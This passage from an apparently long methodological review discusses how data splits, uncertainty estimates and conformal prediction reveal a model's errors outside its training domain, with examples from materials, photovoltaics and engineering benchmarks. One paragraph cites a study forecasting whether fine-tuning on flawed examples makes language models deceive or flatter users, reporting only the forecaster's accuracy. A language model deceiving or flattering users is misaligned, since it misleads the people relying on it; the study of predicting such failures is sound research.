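| D | 20 at 10 kWh, 20 at 20 kWh | 30 | 15 | False reassurance |
| E | 50 at 20 kWh | 20 | 20 | False reassurance |

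City D violates stability because its errors are twice as large as in-domain errors at the same uncertainty. City E satisfies stability but violates dominance because all its points are at the uncertainty limit. A stricter limit of 17 kWh, the average in-domain uncertainty, would have rejected them all.

City B's errors are 40% higher than its uncertainties imply, which a simple comparison would miss. The city passes only because most of its points have the lowest uncertainty. If the sixth city had the same 40% excess but its cleared points were spread across uncertainty levels as the in-domain points are, their mean error would be about 20 kWh, and the rule would fail.

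The developers have two passes in four trials, plus one city that provides no evidence about cleared points. Treating the 175 cleared points as 175 trials would be a mistake, because buildings in one city share a climate and building regulations, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Even a perfect record across a few groups is weak evidence. If the cities were drawn at random from a large population, ten passes out of ten would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

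Splits can also overlap. Yadav and colleagues ran part of their evaluation on repeated random splits of eight datasets, with 20 splits for seven of them and 5 for the eighth. Because the splits share about 90% of their training data, they used a significance test that corrects for the overlap. Pedersen and colleagues report a success rate over 63 training subsets for settings with 512 parallel processes, but their data contain only two such settings. The model ranked the faster one first 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The faster one was in the model's top two 100% of the time because there were only two settings to rank.

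### Kinds of split and what each imitates

The variable in step 1 determines the kind of split.

| Split | What the user holds out | Use it imitates | Common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one cluster out | Cases that an algorithm groups together as similar | Meeting an unfamiliar type of case | The clusters depend on the chosen inputs and on how many clusters the user asks for |
| Leave one element out | All materials that contain one chemical element | Moving to new chemistry | Similar elements remain in the training data |
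| Scaffold | All molecules with the same core ring structure | Starting a new series of drug candidates | Two scaffolds may differ by a single atom |
| Leave one source out | All records from one publication, laboratory or hospital | Use by a new institution | Institutions copy each other's methods |
| Forward in time | Everything after a chosen date | Forecasting, or predicting future discoveries | Each date gives only one trial, and past changes may have been mild |
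| Property range | The highest or lowest outcomes | Searching for record-breaking cases | In real use, nobody knows in advance which cases fall in the range |

The same model's test error can vary widely with how the data are split. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) predicted formation energy, a measure of how stable a compound is, for 9,024 layered crystals. Each crystal combines one of 188 host structures with one of 48 elements inserted between the layers. The root-mean-square error was 0.055 electronvolts per atom under a random split and 0.099 for host structures absent from the training data. It was 0.205 for crystals with energies outside the training range, and 0.199 when they held out whole host groups containing such extreme energies. The random-split figure therefore understates the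 error by a factor of nearly two for new host structures and nearly four for energies outside the training range.

These figures also show why the comparison should use errors in their original units. Many studies report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. Sugiura and Mizoguchi's model had an R² of 0.969 on new hosts and 0.975 on extreme energies, so the second task looks slightly easier even though its error is twice as large. This happens because R² measures squared error relative to the spread of the measured values, which is wide for a set of extreme values.

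A forward split often combines several shifts. In another test, Sugiura and Mizoguchi trained on alloys in the 2018 release of a public materials database and predicted those in the 2021 release. Formation energies went no higher than 1.6 electronvolts per atom in the first set but reached 4.4 in the second, so the later period also had a new property range. Their model's error was 0.881, compared with 2.778 for a neural network trained in the usual way. This combination of shifts is realistic, but it makes the cause of a failure hard to find. The errors also include every held-out alloy, and excluding predictions above an uncertainty limit might have removed many of the worst ones.

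### Splits that are easier than they look

Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues (2020) write in the glossary of *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* that a test set should not overlap with the training set. A random split fails to prevent overlap when the dataset contains many near-copies.

Han and Zhou (2026), in *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics*, found an extreme case of overlap between training and test data in a public archive of perovskite solar cells. Research groups often make several cells from one recipe and report them all. Of the 23,620 cells that Han and Zhou kept, 62% had the same full recorded description as at least one other cell. Under a random split, 56.9% of test cells had such a duplicate in the training set, 95.8% came from a publication that also supplied training cells, and 99.8% came from an institution that did.

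A lookup table that does no learning was built to test how much duplicates in the training set help. It predicts a cell's efficiency as the median efficiency of its duplicates in that set, or the overall median if it has none. On the evaluation set-up used for the best published result, the table's mean absolute error was 2.934 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 2.936 for the published model.

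They then held out progressively larger groups and compared thirteen models. The lowest error on each split was:

| Split | Lowest mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.973 |
| Duplicates kept together | 2.396 |
| New publications | 2.832 |
| New institutions | 2.912 |
| Later years | 3.192 |

The error at a new institution was 48% higher than the random-split error, which had suggested it would be at most about 2 points. It was only 3% higher than the error on new publications. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from using the random-split error, which is too low, as the benchmark. If a user will always apply the model to new recipes, the in-domain test points in step 3 should come from publications not used in training.

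Duplicates can also make a distance-based guard unreliable, although Han and Zhou did not test one. If 56.9% of test cells have an exact copy in the training set, more than half of the in-domain distances are zero. A limit set at the median distance would then reject every new recipe, and even a limit at a high percentile would depend on how often laboratories repeat recipes.

A random split is also a poor way to choose between models. Seven of the models ranked in much the same order across repeated random splits, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. The median correlation between their rankings on a random split and on a split by institution was −0.25. When tested on later years, every neural network did better than every decision-tree-based model. The tree-based models predict by averaging outcomes from the training years, and none predicted an efficiency above 19.4%, although the field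 was improving.

Holding out whole groups does not guarantee a hard test either. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, created over 700 splits of three large materials databases. Each split held out all materials with a given element, with any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or with a given type of crystal symmetry. Many researchers would call any of these splits out-of-distribution. Yet a neural network that represents crystals as graphs reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the single-element splits of one database. A much simpler tree model did so in 68%, and the splits by symmetry were even easier.

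Li and colleagues conclude that most of these splits test only interpolation. They analyzed how the models represent materials and found that the held-out points in most splits lay in regions that the training data covered well. In the splits with poor results, most held-out points lay outside those regions. Symmetry is a weak basis for a split because a slight distortion moves a crystal from one symmetry class to another, so training data with every cubic crystal removed still contain crystals that are almost cubic.

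Holding out an element is a weak test for a similar reason. Most of the models describe an atom by properties such as its row, its column and how strongly it attracts electrons, so a missing element's values fall between those of its neighbours. A language model that read each element's symbol as text lacked these properties, and it performed worst on most of the single-element splits despite its good in-domain accuracy. The same split can therefore be interpolation for one model and extrapolation for another.

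The hard cases were mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. All the models predicted formation energies that were too high for compounds of hydrogen and fluorine. The graph network's predictions for hydrogen compounds had a large average error, but their correlation with the true values was still 0.7, so they could help to rank materials. The amount of training data did not explain why some elements were harder than others. Li and colleagues traced the errors for these three elements mostly to chemical composition, which relates to formation energy differently in their compounds than in the rest of the data.

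Their standard of success is looser than the rule's. The graph network's R² was 0.996 under a random split. At an R² of 0.95, the squared error relative to the spread of the data would be about twelve times as large. A split can therefore count as interpolation in their sense even when the in-domain error is falsely reassuring, so the rule has to be tested on each split by comparing in-domain error with out-of-domain error.

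Easy splits still belong in a test, because a rule that fails on them is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. But passing fifty easy splits is little evidence that the rule will hold on a hard one. On hard splits, a good uncertainty estimate rejects most of the points, which leaves few for testing the rule. The most informative splits require real extrapolation but still have a substantial share of points that the estimate accepts. Users can look for such splits by reporting how far the held-out points lie from the training data. Feng and colleagues measure this as the distance to the nearest training points, to the centre of the data, and to the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points.

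### Matching the split to the use

Two studies of AI systems illustrate how much a test's result depends on what the user holds out. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested language-model agents that operate a microscope. They ran 105 configurations, which differed in the language model, the number of agents and other settings, on a set of 53 tests. They then trained a random forest on the 1,949 results to predict whether a given configuration would pass a given test.

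Johnson and Abshire's random forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 when they held out whole configurations, but only 0.55 when they held out whole tests. This score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. With held-out configurations, the model's strongest predictor was the identity of the test, so it had mostly learned which tests are hard. Johnson and Abshire removed that input when they held out whole tests, because the identity of a test that never appeared in training carries no information. The fall therefore reflects both the new tests and the loss of the best input, but a user with a new task would face both at once. The score of 0.78 is the right one for choosing a configuration for familiar tasks, but it is misleading for unfamiliar ones.

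A simpler model, logistic regression, scored 0.54 and 0.53 on the two splits. Its score barely dropped because it was already poor on the first split, so a small drop is a good sign only when the first score is good.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely further training on flawed examples is to make a language model behave badly in general, for instance by deceiving or flattering users. Their forecaster makes this estimate before the training, using the examples, the model's existing behaviour and how often each kind of failure occurs. The data cover 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To imitate forecasting for a new and stronger model, they held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets. The ROC-AUC was 0.801 on this demanding split and also close to 0.80 on splits that held out models and datasets at random.

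This suggests that stronger models were no harder to forecast than others. It doesn't show how much accuracy the forecaster loses outside its training domain, because both kinds of split hold out models and datasets, and measuring that loss would require an ordinary random split as a baseline. The rule gets better support from the predicted probabilities for the stronger models, which differed from the observed frequencies by only about 0.05 on average. This check is close to the matched comparison in step 7. The test set has 426 forecasts, but they involve only five models, and Chen and colleagues caution that they tried only one split by capability and only datasets of 1,000 examples.

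For numerical variables, the position of the held-out range matters. Feng and colleagues sorted one set of catalysts into seven levels of cobalt content and held out each level in turn. They divided a second set into five equal bands along the main direction of variation in its inputs. The ratio of held-out to in-domain uncertainty formed a U shape:

| Dataset | Lowest group | An interior group | Highest group |
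|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cobalt levels | 2.19 | 0.98 (level 2) | 1.41 |
| Five bands of inputs | 3.23 | 0.78 (band 4) | 1.26 |

This shape comes partly from the model, because Feng and colleagues used a version that multiplies the uncertainty by a factor of one to four, depending on distance from the training data. Even so, the splits test different things. Holding out an interior group tests interpolation, because there is training data on both sides of it. Only one of the seven splits is comparable to predicting above the highest cobalt level, and the average ratio across all seven, 1.25, describes neither interpolation nor this kind of extrapolation.

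Feng and colleagues also ran a harder test, training on the three lowest cobalt levels and predicting the four highest. The adjusted uncertainty was 2.9 times its in-domain value, and the 90% prediction intervals contained all 56 true values. But R² was −7.7, so the squared error was almost nine times that of always predicting the average of those values. Because the figures combine all 56 records, they don't show how many predictions would have fallen within a limit on uncertainty. With uncertainties this high, very few might have, and the split would then provide almost no evidence about the rule.

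### What a pass on past splits leaves open

A model can pass several held-out tests in a row and then fail the next. Pedersen and colleagues trained their random forest on simulation settings with few threads (parallel strands of work within a process) and used it to pick the fastest setting with more threads. It succeeded every time at two threads and at four, and never at eight. They attribute the failure to decision trees' inability to predict beyond their training data. Their timings suggest that it also failed because the fastest setting changed, from one computer at one, two and four threads to eight computers at eight threads. A model that repeated the previous winner would have had the same record. The early splits were passes because nothing relevant had changed yet, and the same can happen with the rule, although this test concerned the ranking of settings rather than their average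 error.

A split can reproduce only differences that already exist in the labelled data. If every half-life in a soil dataset comes from soil at similar temperatures, no way of dividing the chemicals will show how large the model's error is in colder soil. For the Chicago passenger model, a forward split at any date before August 2016 would have tested it on ordinary years, none of which resembled June 2020.

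The statistics of repeated trials have the same limit. The earlier figure of 26% after ten passes holds only if the new domain is drawn from the same population as the ten groups. That may well be true of a sixth city in the same country, but it may not be true of a city on another continent, or of the same city after electricity prices change. Each split checks stability, in the proof's sense, for one past group, and we have to assume that it extends to a new kind of shift.

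A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the rule fails when the user holds out one familiar laboratory, the user has little reason to trust it in an unfamiliar one. The size of the failure also gives a rough idea of the margin to allow, for example if errors in past splits were 40% higher than the rule predicted at the same uncertainty.

### A labelled sample from the new domain

The most reliable check is to randomly sample points the rule has cleared in the new domain and measure their outcomes. The sample reflects any change in that domain, including a change in how outcomes depend on inputs (conditional shift), and the check doesn't assume that past groups resemble the new one. Even a modest sample can rule out frequent large errors.

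Suppose the user decides beforehand what counts as a large error, measures *n* random cleared points and finds none. If the true rate of large errors were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is 9.5% for 30 points, 5% for 59 and 1% for 299. In the soil study, 493 breakdown products fell within the suggested limit on uncertainty. If researchers measured 30 of them, chosen at random, and found no large errors, they could be 95% confident that no more than about a tenth of the 493 predictions were badly wrong.

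When some large errors do turn up, the user needs an estimate of their rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is. For a true rate *p* and an observed rate *p̂*, it states that

$$P(p - \hat p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To be 95% confident that the true rate exceeds the observed one by less than ε, the user needs *n* ≥ ln(20)/(2ε²) points, which is 150 for ε = 0.1. Halving the margin to 0.05 requires four times as many, about 600. Also limiting how far the true rate can lie below the observed one requires 185 points for a margin of 0.1. Because the inequality covers the worst case, it requires more points than necessary when large errors are rare. If none of 150 points has a large error, the earlier formula gives a rate below 2%.

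The rule concerns average error, so the user can test it by computing an upper confidence limit for the mean error of the sampled points. In the invented electricity example, suppose 30 cleared buildings in the sixth city have a mean error of 14 kWh with a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12/√30, or 2.2 kWh, and the upper 95% limit for the mean is 17.7 kWh. This is just above the test error of 17, so the sample is encouraging but doesn't establish that the rule holds. With the same mean and standard deviation from 60 buildings, the limit would be 16.6 kWh, and the rule would pass. The calculation treats the sample mean as roughly normal, which is risky if errors a hundred times larger than usual can occur, because a few of them can dominate the mean. The user should then report the rate of large errors as well.

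All these numbers assume independent random draws from the cleared points. Thirty buildings on one street provide far less information than thirty independent draws, and a sample of the cases that are cheapest to measure may miss the difficult ones. If the user samples from all new points, only the cleared ones count towards *n*. With 60% cleared, as in the soil study, the user needs about 50 measurements to get 30 that count. The result applies only to the population sampled, so a new season, region or batch of chemicals needs a new sample.

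## Do uncertainty estimates rise as fast as errors outside the training data?

Suppose a model's errors triple in a new domain. If its uncertainties triple too, a limit on uncertainty will reject most of the new points, and the rule will do little harm. If its uncertainties hardly change, the limit will accept the points and give false reassurance. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared error and uncertainty by holding out whole ranges, groups and periods of engineering data. Under the most severe shifts, uncertainty usually rose much less than error.

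### A benchmark with three degrees of shift

The benchmark covers 12 methods of producing 95% prediction intervals and seven public datasets. The methods include Gaussian processes, deep ensembles (several neural networks that start training from different random values), models built from decision trees, and four kinds of conformal prediction. For each dataset, Lawal and colleagues chose a shift variable that matches a decision an engineer might face, such as the age of concrete or the air temperature at a power plant. They then tested every method in three ways:

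- In-domain: training and test points come from a random split of the same data.
- Soft shift: new points concentrate at high values of the shift variable, but the training data still reach those values. In six of the datasets, a point one standard deviation above the mean has an 18% chance of going into the training domain, and a point one standard deviation below it has an 82% chance.
- Hard shift: new points all lie beyond a threshold, or come from a different regime such as a new fault or a later season.

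The table lists the hard shifts. Its last column gives the median growth in root-mean-square error, relative to the in-domain test, across the 11 methods that always return a finite interval.

| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Training domain | New domain | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4-fold |
| Turbofan engines | Remaining useful life | One type of fault | An additional type of fault | 1.4-fold |
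| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 | 2-fold |
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6-fold |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing ratio up to 25% | 40% | 5.6-fold |
| Naval | Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70-fold |

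In five of the datasets, the shift variable is one of the model's inputs, so every new point under hard shift is an extrapolation. The exceptions are the engine and Air Quality data, where the training and test inputs overlap and Lawal and colleagues treat the shift as conditional.

They repeated every test with five random seeds, which changed the data split and the models' starting values. They chose each method's settings using only data from the training domain, because a real user would have no labels from the new domain.

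### What happened to coverage and error

In-domain, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under soft shift, average coverage fell only a little for most methods. The deep ensemble covered 91% of new points overall but only 81% in its worst subgroup, and most other methods had a similar gap. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval.

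The next table shows six of those methods. Errors are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the outcome's full range, and all figures are averages over the seven datasets.

| Method | Coverage in-domain | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Error in-domain | Error, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 4.6% | 21.4% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 4.4% | 20.9% |
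| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 5.1% | 36.2% |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 5.0% | 18.5% |

The constant-width method's intervals are equally wide everywhere, so its uncertainty didn't grow at all while its error almost quadrupled. We can roughly estimate how much the deep ensemble's intervals widened. If its in-domain errors were about normal, a 95% interval would have been four times as wide as the root-mean-square error, or 20% of the outcome's range. Under hard shift the average width was 41% of the range, so the intervals became roughly twice as wide while the error grew sevenfold.

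Under hard shift, the constant-width method, NGBoost and the quantile random forest had the smallest errors, but their intervals covered only 40% to 55% of new points, and other methods had better coverage. A statistical test showed no systematic difference between the 11 methods in the overall quality of their intervals, but with only seven datasets it had little power to detect one.

Coverage is closely related to stability, the condition that a given uncertainty must not correspond to a larger error in the new domain. Suppose errors are normal and *r* times as large as the uncertainty implies. With *Z* a standard normal variable, a 95% interval then covers

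$$P\left(|Z| \le \frac{1.96}{r}\right)$$

of the true values, which is 90% for *r* = 1.2, 67% for *r* = 2 and 49% for *r* = 3. A fall in coverage therefore shows that errors have outgrown uncertainties.

Coverage tests intervals, while the rule concerns average error, so either can hold when the other fails. If errors and interval widths both triple, coverage stays at 95%, but the average error is three times the in-domain test error, and only a suitable limit on uncertainty prevents false reassurance. Conversely, suppose the in-domain test error is 0.3 and all the new points have an uncertainty of 0.1 and an expected error of 0.15. Coverage will be poor, but the rule holds. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, add that a method can have correct coverage even when its predictions are biased or its model is wrong. Lawal and colleagues measured coverage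 over all the new points and did not compute the error of those below an uncertainty limit, so their results bear on stability more directly than on the rule as a whole.

### Why the intervals did not widen enough

A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and makes one prediction for each. Any input beyond the last split falls into the outermost region, however far out it lies. In the Energy data, the heating load rises with the share of glazing. For 40% glazing, two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. (These averages come from one of the five seeds.) The intervals come from the same regions, so they did not change either. The five tree-based methods that always return an interval covered 2% to 4% of new points on Energy and none on Yacht. Conformal calibration didn't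 help, because it adds a margin learned at lower glazing, where the predictions were accurate.

A tree-based model gives a building with 40% glazing the same uncertainty as an otherwise identical building with 25%, so any uncertainty limit that accepts the 25% building also accepts the 40% one.

Gaussian process intervals widen away from the training data, but how much depends on the kernel. On Naval, the default squared-exponential kernel produced intervals that covered every new point and averaged twice the width of the outcome's range. With kernels from the Matérn family, which assume a rougher function, the average width fell to 1.4 times the range and coverage fell to 80%. On Energy, the same change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

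An interval wider than the range of possible outcomes is useless as a prediction but works well for the rule, because any sensible limit would reject it. The dangerous result is the 8% on Energy, where the intervals were far too narrow for the errors. The default kernel therefore greatly overestimated uncertainty on one dataset and badly underestimated it on another, and the user could not have known from the training data which to expect.

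Deep ensembles failed in another way. Their intervals tended to widen where errors were larger, but not by enough. The networks in this benchmark extrapolate roughly along straight lines, which worked fairly well on Energy, where the ensemble predicted 24.5. Their disagreement grows only if the lines diverge, so it misses errors that the members share. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and error was 0.65 across the datasets, but the intervals contained only 60% of the true values.

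Uncertainty intervals can widen enough to cover errors far outside the training data. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) uses 40 noisy points from the curve *y* = *x*³, with *x* between −4 and 4, to predict *y* for *x* from −8 to 8. Its calibration accounts for distance from the training data, and the resulting band contained the observations even far outside the training range. The curve reaches 512 at *x* = 8, compared with 64 at *x* = 4, so the uncertainty must have grown greatly. This demonstration on one smooth curve doesn't show how often the method would succeed on real data.

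### Tuning on data from the training domain

Lawal and colleagues tried eight random combinations of settings for most methods and three kernels for Gaussian processes. They fitted each version on four-fifths of the training data and kept whichever gave the best intervals on the remaining fifth. Their score adds the width of each interval to a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, so a method can't score well just by making its intervals very wide or very narrow.

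The tuned settings beat the defaults in 59% of in-domain comparisons and 58% of those under soft shift, but in only 49% under hard shift. The size of the improvement during tuning had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement in-domain and 0.40 under soft shift, but only 0.04 under hard shift. Tuning had no effect on average, but individual results changed greatly in both directions. For the conformal Gaussian process, the tuned kernel made the score 60% better on Energy and 419% worse on Naval.

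Good performance on ordinary validation data is therefore no reason to expect an uncertainty estimate to rise as fast as the errors outside the training domain. Choosing the estimate by its performance on an extrapolation split within the training data might work better, but the benchmark did not test this.

Poorly chosen calibration data can make uncertainty estimates too small even without any shift. The engine data contain many readings from each engine, so randomly chosen readings included engines the model had trained on. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated the conformal methods on these readings, the intervals were 10% to 30% narrower than when they calibrated on separate engines, and coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower. For the constant-width method, coverage fell from 96% to 90% overall and from 90% to 78% in the worst subgroup.

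### A method that can abstain

The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can return an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to abstaining. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*.

Ordinary conformal prediction collects the model's errors on *n* calibration points, adds one imaginary infinite error to represent the new point, and takes the 95% quantile of the list as the margin. The weighted version gives each calibration point a weight *w*(*X*ᵢ), which says how much more common such inputs are in the new domain than in the old one. The infinite error receives the new point's own weight, *w*(*x*), so its share of the total is

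$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_i w(X_i) + w(x)}$$

If this share exceeds 5%, the finite errors make up less than 95% of the total weight, so the 95% quantile is infinite and the method abstains.

By the formula, the method abstains when *w*(*x*) is more than 1/19 of the sum of the calibration weights. In the hard-shift test on Energy, it had 74 calibration points, so it abstained on any building whose weight was more than 3.9 times the average calibration weight. On Yacht it had only 31 points, so the threshold was 1.6 times the average. This lower threshold explains why it abstained on 31% of Yacht's test points even in-domain.

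With accurate weights and enough data, weighted conformal prediction achieves its guaranteed coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it with 90% prediction intervals by simulating covariate shift in data on the noise of aircraft wing sections. Coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell from 90.2% to 82.2% under the shift, and using the exact weights brought it back to 90.8%.

In practice a user has to estimate the weights, which Lawal and colleagues did by training a classifier to distinguish inputs from the two domains. Under soft shift, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95% on six datasets, and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of new points on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is right in that case because no calibration point resembles the new ones.

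It also abstained on 54% of Energy's points and 76% of Yacht's under soft shift, where the two domains overlap. Unequal weights reduce the amount of useful calibration data to an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

which was 12 for Energy and 7 for Yacht. On the four datasets where it exceeded 120, the method abstained on at most 1% of points. Poorly estimated weights were not to blame, since the exact weights led to slightly more abstention, 28% against 26% across six datasets.

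*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related method, which abstained in 93% of simulated trials with an effective sample size of about 7 and in none with 250 calibration points. But effective sample size is only a rough guide. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) finds that the sampling variance of the calibration differs by a factor of two across three shifts with the same effective sample size.

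Abstention acts as a guard by limiting the use of in-domain error to the points the method answers. On the power plant data under hard shift, the method answered 5% of new points, and its intervals contained the true value for 93% of those. On the Concrete data it answered 3%, with only 67% coverage, but that was about eight points per seed. Because the method answered so few points, these results mostly don't test whether in-domain error is a good guide to out-of-domain error.

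### One winter of air-quality readings

The Air Quality data come from a low-cost device beside a road in an Italian city, next to a certified analyser that measured the true carbon monoxide concentration. The model's eight inputs were the device's five sensor readings, the temperature and two measures of humidity. The model trained on hours from March to November 2004 and predicted 2,573 hours from December to early April.

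On any single input, at most 1.6% of the new hours fell outside the training range, so checking all eight inputs would have rejected at most 13% of the hours. Yet the median error across the methods doubled. If error had stayed at its in-domain level on the remaining 87%, the rejected hours would have needed a root-mean-square error nearly five times the in-domain one. That is hard to believe, because coverage was low in every month from December to March. The range check would almost certainly have accepted hours with higher error than the in-domain test suggested.

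The uncertainty estimates gave little more warning. Monthly coverage from December to March was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process and 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble, compared with 93% to 97% for held-out hours from before December. If errors were roughly normal, the Gaussian process's errors were 1.7 to 1.9 times what its uncertainty implied, so its uncertainty rose very little while errors doubled. A conformal method built on trees did better, with coverage of 86% to 93%.

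Lawal and colleagues attribute the failure to conditional shift, since cold weather and ageing sensors change how a given reading relates to the true concentration. But the joint distribution of the inputs probably shifted too, even if the distribution of each input did not. Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 68% of the winter hours, and its effective sample size fell from 579 in-domain to 33, so the classifier must have easily distinguished many of those hours from earlier ones. When the method did make a prediction, it covered the true concentration 95% of the time. No theorem guarantees that coverage, because reweighting the inputs can't correct for a change in how they relate to the concentration.

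Conditional shift did less damage than extrapolation in this benchmark. Average coverage across the 11 methods was 81% on the two datasets with conditional shift and 46% on the five with extrapolation. But conditional shift is harder to notice. In the extrapolation datasets, a simple range check on the shift variable would have rejected every new point, so a user who ran one would never have relied on the rule. The same check would have accepted almost every new point in the air-quality data. The benchmark has only two datasets with conditional shift, too few to show how large the resulting errors usually are.

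### Ranking errors and giving their size

The deep ensemble can have informative widths but low coverage because ranking errors well and having the right scale are separate qualities of an uncertainty estimate. An estimate ranks errors well if points with higher uncertainty tend to have larger errors. It has the right scale if its uncertainties match the size of the errors. Rank correlation measures only ranking, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

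Uncertainty estimates that rank predictions well by their likely error are enough for deciding which predictions to check first. Because the rule compares errors in one domain with errors in another, it also requires the uncertainties to have the same scale relative to the errors in both domains, even if that scale is wrong. If every error doubles in the new domain while the uncertainties stay the same, the ranking is as good as before, but the rule can fail.

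Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, measure this with a growth ratio:

$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{in}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{new}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{in}}}$$

Here σ is the average predicted standard deviation and RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A ratio below 1 means that uncertainty grew by a smaller proportion than error. The models are neural networks that replace slow engineering simulations. In one test, networks trained to predict the air pressure on fastback cars then made predictions for notchbacks, which have a similar shape, and estate cars, which have a much blunter rear.

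| Method | Notchback: error | Notchback: uncertainty | Estate: error | Estate: uncertainty | Estate: growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | +4.5% | +0.1% | +23.5% | +3.9% | 0.84 |
| Dropout | +4.9% | −1.2% | +18.3% | +2.9% | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | +3.7% | +0.7% | +34.6% | +10.8% | 0.82 |

Dropout estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network and measuring how much its predictions change. For every method, uncertainty rose by a smaller proportion than error. Uncertainty was nearly useless as a warning for notchbacks, because average uncertainty distinguished them from fastbacks no better than chance, although errors rose by only 4% to 5%.

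Recalibrating uncertainties with a constant factor cannot make them rise as fast as errors, because the factor multiplies the in-domain and out-of-domain σ equally and cancels out of their ratio. Tangsali and colleagues fitted such factors on fastbacks, which brought coverage on other fastbacks to about 95%. On estate cars, the rescaled ensemble still covered 94.7% of values, averaged over pressure and three friction outputs, even though its pressure error was 35% higher than on fastbacks. Coverage alone would not have revealed that increase.

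A second test used airflow around wing sections at steeper upward and downward angles than any in the training data. The growth ratios were lower, at 0.70 for the Gaussian process and 0.77 for dropout. Tangsali and colleagues also divided each error by its rescaled uncertainty. The root-mean-square of the results should be 1, but it was 4.7 for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. If the Gaussian process's errors had outgrown its uncertainties evenly, a growth ratio of 0.70 would have given a value of only about 1.4, so some errors must have been many times larger than their uncertainties. Dropout's figures are better partly because its predictions were already poor in-domain and had less room to get worse.

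Uncertainty estimates can also miss large errors inside the training domain. In a third dataset of simulated car crashes, seven held-out designs had component thicknesses within the range used for training. Two of them rebounded unusually strongly. The Gaussian process's errors on those two were 3.5 times as large as on the other five, but its uncertainty was practically the same. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large, and its uncertainty was 11% lower. Neither method's uncertainty distinguished the two designs with larger errors, though seven designs is a very small sample.

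Uncertainty estimates can rank errors well and still be far too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a simulator that predicts a four-legged robot's movements one step at a time, feeding each prediction into the next. It used the disagreement among the simulator's five ensemble members as the uncertainty estimate. Over 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of true values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a normal distribution.

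The mismatch also grew with the length of the forecast. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. The same disagreement went with errors almost five times as large in the longer forecast, so a limit chosen on one-step predictions would be badly misleading at 100 steps. Much of the growth occurs because the software feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them, so their differences cannot accumulate as errors do. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%.

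Singh also tried a separate correction factor for each forecast length. With this correction, the expected share of the published model's errors fell within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two, instead of 95%, because very large errors were too common. On recordings that Singh's own retrained models had never seen, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 checks. These results come from one robot with one gait, and no record shows whether the published model had trained on the test recordings.

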